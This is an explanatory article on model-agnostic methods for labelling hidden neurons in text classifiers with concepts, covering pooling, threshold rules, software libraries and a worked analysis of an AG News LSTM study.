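# Model-agnostic methods for labelling the hidden neurons of text classifiers with concepts

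## Text classifiers, hidden neurons and concepts

A text classifier is a program that assigns each document to one of a fixed set of categories, such as spam and ordinary mail, or positive and negative reviews. Most current ones are neural networks, which compute layers of intermediate numbers between the input text and the output category. Training determines how these numbers are computed, without anyone deciding what they should mean. Each component of these hidden layers is called a neuron (some papers write "unit"), and the number it produces for a particular text is its activation. Neuron labelling tries to find which property of a text makes a given neuron's activation high, and to describe that property in words that a person can check, such as "software" or "legal language".

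Researchers call such a property a concept, though the term is loose. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2021) defines a concept as a group of words that share a linguistic property, such as words ending in "-ed" or names of cities.

### From a text to a class

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or, in some networks, single characters. A lookup table then replaces each token with a vector of learned numbers, its embedding. The word-based networks compared in *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification* (Zhang, Zhao and LeCun, 2015) use embeddings of 300 numbers. The resulting sequence of vectors varies in length with the text, so an encoder has to turn it into a representation of fixed size.

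An LSTM (long short-term memory network) processes the tokens in order and updates its state after each one. Learned gates control how much of the old state is kept. The final state, or the mean of the outputs at all positions, represents the whole text.

A convolutional network slides filters along the sequence, and each filter computes a weighted sum over a window of a few tokens. Max-pooling then keeps only each filter's largest value in each stretch of text.

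A transformer is a stack of layers, each with an attention step that mixes information between tokens and a feed-forward step that transforms each token's vector separately. For classification, developers often use the vector of a special marker token to represent the whole text.

After the encoder comes a dense layer. Each of its neurons takes a weighted sum of all the numbers in the encoder's vector $x$, adds a constant (the bias), and applies the rectified linear unit, ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive ones alone. A last layer computes one score per class, again as a weighted sum. These scores are the logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

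$$h = \max(0,\,Wx + b), \qquad z = Vh + c, \qquad p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $h$ holds the activations of the hidden neurons, $z$ the logits and $p_k$ the probability of class $k$. Training sets the weights $W$ and $V$ and the biases $b$ and $c$.

Take a toy network with two hidden neurons and two classes, Sci/Tech and Sports. For the headline "Chipmaker ships software update" the encoder gives $x = (2, 1)$. Neuron 1 has weights $(1, -0.5)$ and no bias, and neuron 2 has weights $(-0.5, 1)$ and a bias of 0.5:

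$$h_1 = \max(0,\; 2 - 0.5) = 1.5, \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\; -1 + 1 + 0.5) = 0.5$$

The Sci/Tech logit weighs the two neurons by $(2, -1)$ and the Sports logit by $(-1, 2)$, with no biases:

$$z_{\text{Sci/Tech}} = 3 - 0.5 = 2.5, \qquad z_{\text{Sports}} = -1.5 + 1 = -0.5$$

Softmax gives Sci/Tech a probability of about 95% and Sports about 5%. Suppose the encoder gives $x = (0, 1)$ for "Striker scores twice in cup final". Neuron 1's weighted sum is $-0.5$, which ReLU sets to zero, while neuron 2 outputs 1.5. The logits are $-1.5$ for Sci/Tech and $3$ for Sports, so softmax gives Sports a probability of about 99%.

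Neuron 1 gives 1.5 for the software headline and 0 for the football one. Neuron labelling starts from numbers like these, but two texts are too few to choose a label, because "software", "companies", "product news" and "headlines with no person in them" all fit. The encoder and $W$ determine what activates neuron 1, while $V$ determines how the neuron affects the decision (here it raises the score for Sci/Tech and lowers the score for Sports). A label can therefore correctly describe the texts that activate the neuron without describing its effect on the decision.

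Sajjad and colleagues count 768 output neurons in each layer of BERT base, a widely used transformer. Each neuron has a value for every token, so getting one number per text means aggregating over the tokens or using the marker token. They define a neuron as a single output dimension of any network component. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, use the word more narrowly, for the intermediate dimensions inside a transformer's feed-forward step. There are typically four times as many of these as there are numbers in a token's vector. Two papers on "the neurons of a transformer" may therefore be about different things.

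### AG News

Much work on topic classification uses AG News, a collection of short news items. ComeToMyHead, an academic news search engine, gathered the articles from more than 2,000 sources, according to the review *Deep Learning Based Text Classification* (2020). Zhang and colleagues started from a corpus of 496,835 articles, kept the four largest categories (World, Sports, Business and Sci/Tech), and used only each article's title and description. An early version of their paper, *Text Understanding from Scratch* (2015), lists category sizes from 81,456 articles for World down to 41,194 for Sci/Tech. The researchers randomly drew 30,000 training texts and 1,900 test texts from each category, for totals of 120,000 and 7,600. Since the four categories are equally represented, random guessing gives 25% accuracy. One Sports item, which appears in *A Multilingual Encoding Method for Text Classification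 and Dialect Identification* (2019), has the title "Giddy Phelps Touches Gold for First Time" and a one-sentence description of the swimmer's world record.

The dataset is old but still used. *Attention-Guided Feature Fusion (AGFF) Model for Integrating Statistical and Semantic Features* (2025) uses the same split. Das, Dalal and Hitzler (2025) also use it in *Hidden Neuron Activation Analysis on Labeled Text Data*, where they label the 64 neurons in the last dense layer of an LSTM classifier.

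The dataset is also easy to classify. The lowest error that Zhang and colleagues measured on it, 7.64%, came from a linear classifier with no hidden neurons, using weighted counts of short word sequences. Counts of single words gave 11.19%, and their LSTM gave 13.94%. Since counts of single words are enough to classify almost nine texts in ten correctly, a network can probably do well with neurons that respond to little more than topical vocabulary. Finding a "software" neuron here is therefore less surprising than it would be on a task that depended on word order.

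### Words, layers and single neurons

Most tools for explaining a classifier's decision, such as putting the software headline under Sci/Tech, identify the words that influenced it. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which deletes random subsets of words from the text, records the classifier's output for each altered version, and fits a small linear model to the results, giving more weight to versions close to the original. The weights of that linear model are the explanation, and a cap on the number of words keeps it readable. In their example, a classifier separates posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME showed that it relied on "Posting", "Host" and "Re" for one of its predictions. "Posting" occurs in 22% of the training texts, and 99% of those belong to the atheism class, so the classifier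 had learned an accidental pattern in the data.

SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, also gives every word a number, but derives it from the Shapley value of cooperative game theory. Write $f(S)$ for the expected output when only the words in the set $S$ are known, and $F$ for the set of all words in the text. The value of word $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr]$$

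which is the average change that the word brings when it joins the others, over all orders of joining. Take a two-word text, "software update", and let the probability of Sci/Tech be 0.25 with neither word known, 0.75 with only "software", 0.35 with only "update" and 0.95 with both. "Software" adds 0.50 if it comes first and 0.60 if it comes second, so its value is 0.55. "Update" gets 0.15 by the same reckoning. The two sum to 0.70, exactly the distance from 0.25 to 0.95. Lundberg and Lee prove that no other way of splitting a prediction into per-word contributions has this property together with two further ones that they consider desirable, one of which is that a word's value must not fall when a change to the model leaves its contribution equal or larger.

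LIME and the general version of SHAP need access only to the network's inputs and outputs. They explain the network's output for one text at a time, without showing what the hidden layers do.

Probing examines a whole layer of a text classifier at once. A researcher freezes the trained classifier, collects a layer's vectors for many texts, and trains a second, usually simple, classifier (the probe) to predict some property from those vectors. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) gives the example of probing a sentiment model's layers for parts of speech. If the probe does well, the layer contains information about the property. But a good result is hard to interpret, because probes extract a fair amount of information even from randomly initialised networks, and a flexible probe can memorise its training data. To check for memorisation, some researchers retrain the probe on shuffled labels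 and report the difference in accuracy. Worse, as Belinkov points out, the original model may not use the information the probe finds.

Neuron labelling concerns one coordinate of that vector, and aims to find which texts, out of many, make the neuron respond and what those texts have in common. *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, a survey by Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023), uses this distinction to divide its field into neuron-level and layer-level explanations. The two overlap somewhat, because the weights of a linear probe rank the neurons by their usefulness for a property, so a probe can be used to search for a "software" neuron. But that search starts from a concept rather than a neuron, so it misses any neuron that responds to something nobody thought to probe for.

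All three kinds of tool could be right about the software headline at once. LIME might attribute the classification to the word "software", a probe might recover company names from the layer, and neuron 1 might respond to product launches.

### From image units to the sentiment neuron

The systematic version of neuron labelling began with images. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, assembled a dataset, Broden, in which people had marked which pixels show a lamp, a leg, a striped texture and so on, for more than a thousand concepts. They ran the images through a convolutional network and recorded each unit's activations, which for an image form a coarse map of where the unit responds. For each unit they then kept only the top 0.5% of its activations over the whole dataset, scaled the map up to the size of the image, and compared the surviving region $M_k(x)$ of unit $k$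 with the marked region $L_c(x)$ of concept $c$:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

This score, called "intersection over union", is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. A unit counted as a detector for a concept if its score for that concept exceeded 0.04, and its label was the concept with the highest score.

The threshold of 0.04 is low. If a unit responds on 100 pixels and lamps cover 160, an overlap of 10 pixels is enough to reach it (10/250). It is low partly because a region that covers about 0.5% of the pixels cannot overlap much, as a share of the union, with a concept that covers 5%. Bau and colleagues found that other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks. They also had people rate the labels. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image network, raters accepted 71%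 of the automatic labels as descriptive, compared with 91% of labels written by humans. In the first layer the figures were 37% and 82%, partly because Broden had too few words for low-level patterns.

Their most important experiment tested whether it makes sense to label single units. A layer's activations form a vector, and rotating that vector at random loses no information, because the next layer could undo the rotation. If concepts were no more aligned with the units than with any other directions, the rotated coordinates would be as easy to label as the original units. But after the rotation, the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. So in that network, training had aligned concepts with individual units more than with random directions. Lee and colleagues cite a later study that qualifies this result without overturning it. In that study, weighted combinations of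 units represented concepts better than single units did.

A follow-up, *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), tested what the units do by removing them from a scene classifier. The intact classifier told ski resorts from other scenes with 81.4% accuracy, where chance is 50%. Removing the 4 of 512 units most important for "ski resort" cut this to 64.0%. Removing 20 cut it to 53.5% but barely changed accuracy over all scene classes.

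Text has no pixels to mark, so a direct copy of the method can only record whether a concept is present in a sentence or document. The best-known early finding in text was a by-product of other work. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a variant of the LSTM with 4,096 units to predict the next byte in 82 million Amazon product reviews, without sentiment labels. When they then trained a linear classifier on the model's final state to recognise sentiment, they found one unit that tracked sentiment closely. A simple threshold on that unit alone classified IMDB film reviews with 92.30% accuracy, compared with 92.88% for all 4,096 units together. Earlier work had found units that track position in a line or whether text is inside a quotation, but none so closely related to meaning.

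Fixing the unit's value also changed what the model wrote. The model generated enthusiastic reviews at 1 and complaints at −1, though some of the complaints still contained a kind sentence.

Radford and colleagues concluded from the small gap between 92.30% and 92.88% that almost everything the model retained about sentiment was in this one neuron. That does not quite follow, because the other units might carry the same information. *On Interpretability and Feature Representations* (Donnelly and Roegiest, 2019) reports signs of such duplication. Removing the neuron only marginally affected a sentiment classifier and sometimes improved it, and 100 randomly chosen neurons made better features than the sentiment neuron did. One neuron can therefore be enough to detect a concept without being necessary for detecting it. Other neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated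 concepts. In later language models, *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* locates sentiment mostly along a single direction in activation space rather than in a single neuron.

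## What lets a neuron-labelling method work on any architecture

The image networks of Bau and colleagues have little in common with the LSTM of Radford and colleagues, but both groups could record each unit's activations on many inputs. Researchers often call neuron labelling "model-agnostic" because every neural network has activations to record, though it fits only the weaker of the term's two meanings.

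### Two senses of "model-agnostic"

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, use "model-agnostic" for explanations that treat the model as a black box, as LIME does. They applied LIME to random forests, support vector machines, nearest-neighbour classifiers and neural networks. In one example, they used the same kind of bar chart of word weights to explain how a logistic regression on single words and an LSTM on sentence embeddings each classify the sentiment of "This is not bad."

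Neuron labelling is at best architecture-independent, meaning that it works on any network whose activations the researcher can read. It cannot work on every classifier, because a random forest has no hidden neurons, and a commercial classifier that returns only a category gives the researcher no access to its neurons.

Neuron labelling also loses two advantages that Ribeiro and colleagues claim for black-box explanations, which are that switching models takes little work and that models are easy to compare. After a switch, a researcher has to label every neuron again, because neuron 12 of the new network is unrelated to neuron 12 of the old one, even if the networks differ only in their random starting weights. Comparison is also harder, because the entries in two lists of neuron labels don't correspond, whereas LIME explains both classifiers in terms of the same words.

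The literature on neuron labelling uses "model-agnostic" loosely. In *Toward a Neurosymbolic Understanding of Hidden Neuron Activations*, Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2026) describe the image method that Das and colleagues adapted to text as model-agnostic, but they also mark all six families of methods in their comparison table as model-agnostic. One of these is Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at a network's last convolutional layer, which many networks lack. Das and colleagues, all three of whom also worked on the image paper, write that Grad-CAM and similar methods apply to text only in convolutional networks.

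A gradient measures how much the output changes when a number inside the network changes slightly. Access to gradients does not by itself make a method portable across architectures. For example, layer-wise relevance propagation passes a prediction's score backwards through the network and splits it among each layer's inputs, keeping the total the same. Applying it to Mamba, a recurrent alternative to the transformer, required tailored rules, which *MambaLRP* (2024) presents. This version also needs stored activations and gradients, which owners of proprietary models may not release.

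| | Black-box methods | Activation-reading methods | Gradient-using methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | LIME, the general version of SHAP | neuron labelling, probing | Grad-CAM, MambaLRP |
| Access needed | inputs and outputs | a hidden layer's activations for chosen inputs | activations, plus derivatives of the output |
| Random forest | works | nothing to read | no gradients |
| Online service that returns only scores | works | does not work | does not work |
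| Work needed for a new architecture | little or none | choosing where to read and how to get one number per neuron | the same, and sometimes new propagation rules |

Testing whether a neuron affects the decision requires the ability to overwrite an activation while the network runs, in addition to what the middle column lists.

### The minimal interface

A labelling method needs a function $a_j(t)$ that gives one number for neuron $j$ on text $t$, a collection $D$ of probe texts, and a source of concepts $C$ with some way of telling whether a text contains a concept ($c(t) = 1$) or not ($c(t) = 0$). It then picks the concept whose presence best matches the activations:

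$$\hat{c}_j = \arg\max_{c \in C}\; \mathrm{score}\bigl(\{(a_j(t),\, c(t)) : t \in D\}\bigr)$$

Methods differ in the score they use, and some have a language model write the concept instead of choosing it from a list. The claim to architecture independence is based entirely on the absence of layers, tokens and attention from the formula, and it holds only because the function $a_j$ hides everything that differs between networks.

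The probe texts also limit what a method can find. Dalal and colleagues ran 1,370 images through their network, and 14 of the 64 neurons in the layer they studied stayed at zero for every image. Those neurons may be useless, or they may respond to something that none of the images showed. Similarly, a neuron that responds to recipes would look useless if the probe texts came from AG News.

The choice of layer also affects how easily a method carries over to other architectures. Dalal and colleagues read the last dense layer, on the grounds that early layers of an image network respond to lines and textures, while late ones respond to things like faces and roads, which better suit their vocabulary of concepts. In a text classifier, this layer usually comes after the encoder, so it gives one number per neuron without further work. But it is also the layer closest to the categories, so labels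 found there may be little more than topic names. Earlier layers are harder to match across networks. Layer 6 is the end of a six-layer transformer but the middle of a twelve-layer one, and an LSTM may have only one layer.

### One number from many tokens

For a neuron inside the encoder, the researcher has to pool the values for all tokens into one value. Suppose a neuron outputs 4 for the word "software" in an eight-word text A and 0 for the other seven words. In a four-word text B, about a lawsuit, it outputs 1 for every word.

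| Pooling rule | Text A | Text B |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 4 | 1 |
| Mean | 0.5 | 1 |
| Sum | 4 | 4 |
| Last token | 0 (if "software" is not the last word) | 1 |

For the same network, neuron and texts, ranking by the maximum puts A first and suggests the label "software", while ranking by the mean puts B first and suggests "legal language".

Longer texts bias the maximum upward because they have more chances to contain a high value, and they dilute a single strong response in the mean. Unless the probe texts are about equally long, a label may partly reflect their length. AG News items are short, so this is a smaller problem for them than for court judgments.

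Reading a single token avoids pooling, but which token to read depends on the architecture. In BERT, every position can draw on the whole text, so the marker token at the start works. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so a neuron's value at the first token does not depend on the words that follow, and it is the same for every text that begins with that token. The last token is the sensible choice for GPT-2 because it can draw on the whole text.

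### Which parts of a transformer count as neurons

Work on language models often uses "neuron" in Feldhus and Kopf's narrow sense, to mean only an intermediate dimension of the feed-forward step. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing the internals of these models, has 8.6 million feed-forward neurons from 10 models, with explanations, and lists attention heads separately.

Even these intermediate neurons are not all of one kind. *Distributed Specialization* (2025) gives the older form, in which the neurons are the entries of $\phi(W_{\text{in}}x + b_{\text{in}})$. The function $\phi$ is typically GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. Many newer models, including Llama and Gemma, have gated neurons instead, whose activation is a product of two terms. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) gives the version called SwiGLU:

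$$a = \mathrm{Swish}(x_{\text{gate}}) \cdot x_{\text{in}}, \qquad \mathrm{Swish}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

$x_{\text{gate}}$ and $x_{\text{in}}$ are each a weighted sum of the layer's input, with separate weights. When $x_{\text{gate}} = 2$, the neuron's activation is about 5.3 if $x_{\text{in}} = 3$ and about $-5.3$ if $x_{\text{in}} = -3$. The activation then multiplies a vector of output weights, as *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) sets out, so the two cases send the later layers vectors of equal size in opposite directions. A method that looks only for high activations will therefore miss the negative case, even though the response is just as strong.

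All these definitions take the network's own coordinates as the things to label, and whether those are the right axes is a separate problem.

### Where a threshold rule breaks

Many labelling methods first sort the probe texts into a positive set, which activates the neuron strongly, and a negative set, which activates it weakly or not at all. Dalal and colleagues put an input in the positive set if its activation is at least 80% of the neuron's highest activation over all probe inputs, and in the negative set if its activation is at most 20% of that maximum. They call these percentages their "best guess", and Das and colleagues use the same ones for text.

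The rule suits a ReLU neuron that is usually near zero and sometimes clearly above it, but even then its cut-offs depend on a single text. If a neuron's highest activation on the 7,600 test texts of AG News is 5, and 200 texts reach at least 4, those 200 form the positive set and texts with activations up to 1 form the negative set. Adding one garbled text with an activation of 12 raises the cut-offs to 9.6 and 2.4. The positive set then contains only the garbled text, and texts with activations between 1 and 2.4, which were in neither set before, become negative examples.

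The rule fails for a silent ReLU neuron: both cut-offs are 0 when $M = 0$, so every text belongs to both sets. Dalal and colleagues left their 14 silent neurons out of the analysis.

Other activation functions cause different failures:

- GELU can give slightly negative values, down to about $-0.17$. If a neuron stays between $-0.15$ and $-0.05$ on all probe texts, then $0.8M$ is $-0.04$, which is higher than the maximum, and the positive set is empty.
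- A neuron with a high baseline, say between 10 and 12 on every text, has cut-offs of 9.6 and 2.4. All texts are then positive and none negative, even if the difference between 10 and 12 is exactly what carries the information.
- The function tanh gives values between $-1$ and $1$, and the usual BERT classifier applies it in the dense layer just before the class scores. Both ends of the range can matter, as with the sentiment unit (praise at 1, complaints at $-1$). The rule would put complaints in the negative set together with texts that express no sentiment, so the label could at most describe half of what the unit does.

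Cut-offs based on rank are less sensitive to outliers than cut-offs based on a fraction of the maximum activation. The top 0.5% that Bau and colleagues kept would be 38 of the 7,600 texts, and the garbled item would displace only one of them. However, the positive set would be the same size whether the neuron responds to ten texts or two thousand, and for a silent neuron the 38 texts would be arbitrary. For neurons that take both positive and negative values, a researcher can label the two ends of the range separately. These choices are not difficult, but someone has to make them for each kind of neuron, and a method that fixes its cut-offs for ReLU in advance is not architecture-independent in practice.

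### Reading activations with current software

Much of the remaining work is finding the right component in someone else's code, because each implementation names the parts of a transformer differently. *nnterp* (2025) describes a library that uses a table of each architecture's names to translate them into one scheme. When it loads a model, it checks, among other things, that outputs have the expected shapes, that attention probabilities add up to 1 and that overwriting an activation changes the output. These checks catch wrongly identified components, which can still produce plausible numbers. The standardisation does not extend to architectures such as LSTMs, which have no attention probabilities to check.

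*Interpreto* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025) presents a library that covers more of the labelling process. The user names a split point by its path in the code or by a layer number. The library runs the texts through the model and records that layer's output as an array of shape texts × tokens × neurons. The user then chooses a unit of analysis, such as the token, word, sentence or whole text, and a rule for pooling the token values. The default is the mean, according to *ModelWithSplitPoints*, Interpreto's documentation page for this step. Another option, the signed maximum, keeps the value furthest from zero, along with its sign. For a neuron that gives $-1$ and $-3$ on two tokens, it returns $-3$, while the ordinary maximum returns $-1$.

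For classifiers, the documentation strongly recommends using the marker token, which the library assumes is the first token of the text. According to the documentation, the library raises an error if the model is not a classifier. A GPT-2 classifier would pass that check, but the user would get activations that depend only on the first token.

Interpreto's *Neurons as Concepts* documents an option that passes the recorded activations on unchanged and treats each coordinate as a concept. The point where the user splits the model therefore determines what counts as a neuron. Splitting BERT base at a numbered layer gives 768 numbers per token, which are neurons in the broad sense used by Sajjad and colleagues but not in the narrow sense used by Feldhus and Kopf. To get the feed-forward neurons, the user has to give the path to the feed-forward component.

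Interpreto's project page, *Interpretability toolbox for LLMs*, advertises access to "any layer in any HuggingFace language model" (Hugging Face is the main public repository of such models). Poché and colleagues list a narrower tested range of 16 architectures, from BERT to Qwen3, all of them transformers. T5, which has separate parts for reading and writing text, needs a special case in the code when it generates text, though a developer notes that this should become unnecessary. The library rejects models that aren't in Hugging Face format, so a researcher would have to wrap a home-made LSTM, like the one for AG News, as a Hugging Face model before loading it.

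Reading activations correctly does not guarantee a useful label. In one example, Poché and colleagues took a classifier built on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and recorded the marker token's activations for 1,000 AG News texts. They extracted 20 recurring activation patterns for each class and had a language model label them. One label was "Language features that explicitly reference entities, events, or dates", which fits almost any news item. Interpreto does not yet have a separate measure of how well a label fits.

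### Evidence that a method transfers

Running a program on 16 architectures shows only that it can read the neurons' activations in each. Showing that a labelling method transfers would require its labels to pass the same test on several architectures. The studies that call their method model-agnostic did not try this. Dalal and colleagues trained six networks, all convolutional, and kept the most accurate one. Das and colleagues trained an ordinary LSTM, a bidirectional LSTM and a convolutional network, but analysed only the ordinary LSTM.

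*Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) applied three other interpretability techniques, developed on transformers, to the recurrent models Mamba and RWKV. One steers a model's output by adding a vector to its activations, another reads off the model's provisional prediction at each layer, and the third tries to recover correct answers from a model trained to give false ones. The techniques mostly worked. However, the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) holds that many techniques do not directly apply to such models. Both can be right, because all three techniques use a layer's vectors, which recurrent models also have, while a technique that inspects attention weights has no obvious counterpart in them. Neuron labelling depends only on activations, so the results from Paulo and colleagues are mildly encouraging, but they did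 not label neurons.

A proper test would train an LSTM, a convolutional network and a transformer on the same texts, several times each with different random starts, to separate differences between architectures from differences between runs. The researchers would fix the layer, pooling, thresholds and concepts beforehand, since adjusting them for each network would hide the dependence on architecture they want to measure. They would also count the inactive neurons, because leaving them out could make an architecture with more of them look better. Dalal and colleagues, for example, regard the labels of 20 neurons as confirmed, which is 40% of the 50 active neurons but 31% of all 64.

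The choice of which layer to test also matters. If all three networks end in a dense ReLU layer of 64 neurons, success there would show that the method works on dense ReLU layers, whatever encoder sits below them. That would be useful, but it wouldn't show that the method works on any architecture. A more demanding test would use neurons inside the encoders, where the choices about pooling and activation functions matter.

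Researchers can also check a labelling method for consistency without deciding which labels are correct. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) compares feed-forward neurons across independently trained transformers by giving the models the same inputs and correlating the activations. Two neurons match if each is the other's closest counterpart. If a matched pair responds to nearly the same texts, a labelling method should give both neurons the same label. The calculation does not require either network to be a transformer, but the researcher must first reduce each neuron's activations on a text to one number.

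The 80% rule could fail this check even on perfectly matched neurons. If one neuron gives 0, 1 and 5 on three texts and its counterpart in another network gives 20, 21 and 25, their correlation is exactly 1. For the first neuron, the rule puts the third text in the positive set and the other two in the negative set. For the second, the cut-offs are 20 and 5, so all three texts are positive and there are no negative texts to contrast them with.

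## The AG News study, from activations to tested labels

Das and colleagues applied the 80% rule to the 64 ReLU neurons in the last dense layer of their AG News classifier, a layer that suits the rule. They presented the work in a paper at the K-CAP conference in December 2025. A tutorial chapter by Dalal, Sen Sarma and colleagues, *Neurosymbolic Hidden Neuron Analysis in Convolutional Neural Networks*, describes the same experiment at greater length and includes labels and test sentences that the paper leaves out. All three of the paper's authors also co-wrote the chapter.

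The AG News study adapts a method from *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods* (Dalal, Rayan and colleagues, 2024), which labelled neurons in an image model by concept induction, a logical search through about two million categories from Wikipedia. The text version keeps the thresholds and the statistical test but replaces the logical search with word statistics and a dictionary.

### Training the classifier and sorting the texts

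The researchers trained the three networks with the same number of layers and the same settings. They did no tuning because they only needed a competent network to examine. They kept the LSTM because it was the most accurate, at 90% on the test texts, against 89% for the bidirectional LSTM and 88% for the convolutional network. It was only about one percentage point more accurate, though, than Zhang and colleagues' linear classifier, which used single-word counts.

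The researchers then ran all 7,600 test texts through the trained network, recorded the 64 activations for each text, and used the 80% and 20% cut-offs to form a positive and a negative set for every neuron.

This example uses neuron 55 because the chapter prints some of its test sentences. The label and test results are real, but the activations and word counts are invented to show the arithmetic. Suppose the neuron's highest activation on the test texts is 6.0, which makes the cut-offs 4.8 and 1.2. Suppose also that 400 texts reach 4.8 and 5,000 stay at or below 1.2. The method ignores the remaining 2,200 texts when choosing the label.

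### Choosing the words

The researchers split the positive texts into words, reduced each word to its dictionary form and kept only the nouns. They ranked these by TF-IDF (term frequency times inverse document frequency), a weight that is high for a word that occurs often in one text but in few texts overall. The usual form is

$$\mathrm{tfidf}(w,d) = \mathrm{tf}(w,d)\cdot\ln\frac{N}{\mathrm{df}(w)}$$

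where $\mathrm{tf}(w,d)$ is the number of times word $w$ occurs in text $d$, $N$ is the number of texts in the collection, and $\mathrm{df}(w)$ is the number of those texts that contain $w$. A word that occurs in every text gets a weight of zero, since $\ln 1 = 0$.

Finally, they dropped nouns that were also prominent in the negative set. Take three nouns that occur at most once per text, in 190 ("software"), 1,520 ("company") and 1,140 ("week") of the 7,600 texts. Averaging the weights over each set gives:

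| Noun | Positive texts with it (of 400) | Negative texts with it (of 5,000) | $\ln(N/\mathrm{df})$ | Mean weight, positive set | Mean weight, negative set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| software | 120 | 50 | 3.69 | 1.11 | 0.04 |
| company | 140 | 1,000 | 1.61 | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| week | 60 | 800 | 1.90 | 0.28 | 0.30 |

The label clearly keeps "software" and drops "week". Whether it keeps "company" depends on how large a difference the researchers required, and neither account gives that number. The real labels include both outcomes, with "software, code, internet" for neuron 55 and "software, code, company" for neuron 60.

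TF-IDF also has several variants, and neither account specifies one. If the collection were the positive set alone, $N$ would be 400, and "software" would average 0.36 and "company" 0.37, reversing their ranking. The word that best characterises a neuron is likely to be common in its positive set, so counting document frequencies only there lowers its score.

### From words to dictionary senses

The surviving nouns are only strings of letters, so the researchers turned them into concepts by looking them up in WordNet, a lexical database that groups English words into sets of synonyms. Each set stands for one sense, so "code" appears in separate sets for a body of law, a cipher and the text of a program. Each set also has links to broader and narrower senses.

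For an ambiguous noun, the researchers chose the sense that is most frequent in a reference corpus. This makes the step automatic, but it ignores how the positive texts use the noun. If "code" always means program code in the positive texts but most often means a legal code in the reference corpus, the neuron gets the legal sense.

It is also unclear whether the commas in a label such as "software, code, internet" mean "and" or "or". In the image version they mean "and", because Dalal and colleagues accept a web image for a two-part label only if it matches both parts. In the text version they seem to mean "or". One of the chapter's target sentences for "iraq, gaza_strip, baghdad" mentions Baghdad and Iraq but not Gaza, and another mentions only the Gaza Strip. So the label means "Iraq or Gaza", which is closer to a region or a type of news than to a single concept.

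### Two rounds of generated sentences

Eleven of the 64 neurons were excluded before testing, because they never activated on any test text or because their words had no noun sense in WordNet. For each of the other 53, the researchers had GPT-4 write 20 sentences that contained the labelled concept and 20 that did not. They used half of each group in a first round of testing and half in a second.

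One of neuron 55's target sentences is about a fintech startup releasing "blockchain-based software to secure internet transactions", and another is about an open-source code repository in Berlin. Its non-target sentences include one on a retailer's quarterly earnings and one on Russian diplomats.

A sentence counts as activating the neuron if it produces an activation above 80% of the neuron's maximum. The researchers consider a label confirmed if at least 80% of the target sentences, or eight of the ten, activate the neuron. In both rounds, 90% of target sentences and 20% of non-target sentences activated neuron 55.

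| Stage | Neurons remaining |
|---|---|
| Last dense layer | 64 |
| Neurons with a label to test | 53 |
| Target activation rate of at least 80% in round one | 31 in the text, 32 in the tables |
| At least 80% again in round two | 25 |
| Mann-Whitney $p$ below 0.05 in round two | 23 |

Neither account explains the small mismatch between 31 and 32. Seven of the 32 neurons in the table are missing from the final 25. They include both neurons labelled "oil, lipid, monetary_value", one of the four company neurons that had passed, and neuron 63, labelled "gaza_strip, iraq, israeli".

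Ten sentences are a coarse test. A neuron that responds to 70% of all possible target sentences still has a 38% chance of passing a given round, and one that responds to exactly 80% has a 54% chance of failing at least one of the two. So some of the seven probably dropped out by bad luck, and some of the 25 may have stayed in by good luck. The second round makes lucky passes less likely, because a neuron has to pass both.

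### The Mann-Whitney test

A target activation rate alone cannot show that a neuron is selective, because a neuron that responded strongly to every English sentence would score 100%. The researchers therefore also compared target and non-target activations with the Mann-Whitney U test, which uses only the order of the values, so it does not require them to follow a bell curve.

The test pairs every target sentence with every non-target sentence, so ten of each give 100 pairs. $U$ is the number of pairs in which the non-target sentence activates the neuron more strongly, with ties counting as half. If the label made no difference, $U$ would be around 50, half the number of pairs. The standard deviation of $U$ under that assumption is $\sqrt{n_1n_2(n_1+n_2+1)/12}$, where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the sizes of the two groups.

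If all ten target sentences activate the neuron more strongly than all ten non-target sentences, $U$ is 0 and

$$z = \frac{0 - 50}{\sqrt{10\cdot 10\cdot 21/12}} = \frac{-50}{13.23} = -3.78$$

This is the lowest possible value for two groups of ten. The $p$-value, which is the probability of a separation at least this strong if the label made no difference, is about 0.0002 by the normal approximation. An exact count gives about 0.00001, because only two of the 184,756 ways to divide 20 ranks into two groups of ten separate the groups completely.

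Twenty of the 25 neurons, including neuron 55, have this lowest value, so the $z$-scores cannot rank them against each other. A neuron whose weakest target activation is barely above its strongest non-target activation gets the same score as one with a much larger gap.

The other five scores convert back into whole numbers of pairs. Neuron 37, labelled "space, attribute", has $U = 1$, and neuron 60 has $U = 2$. The remaining three are all labelled "company, institution". Neuron 38 has $U = 23$ ($p = 0.045$), neuron 62 has $U = 26$ ($p = 0.076$), and neuron 52 has $U = 30$ ($p = 0.14$). For neuron 52, the sentence without the concept produced the stronger activation in almost a third of the pairs.

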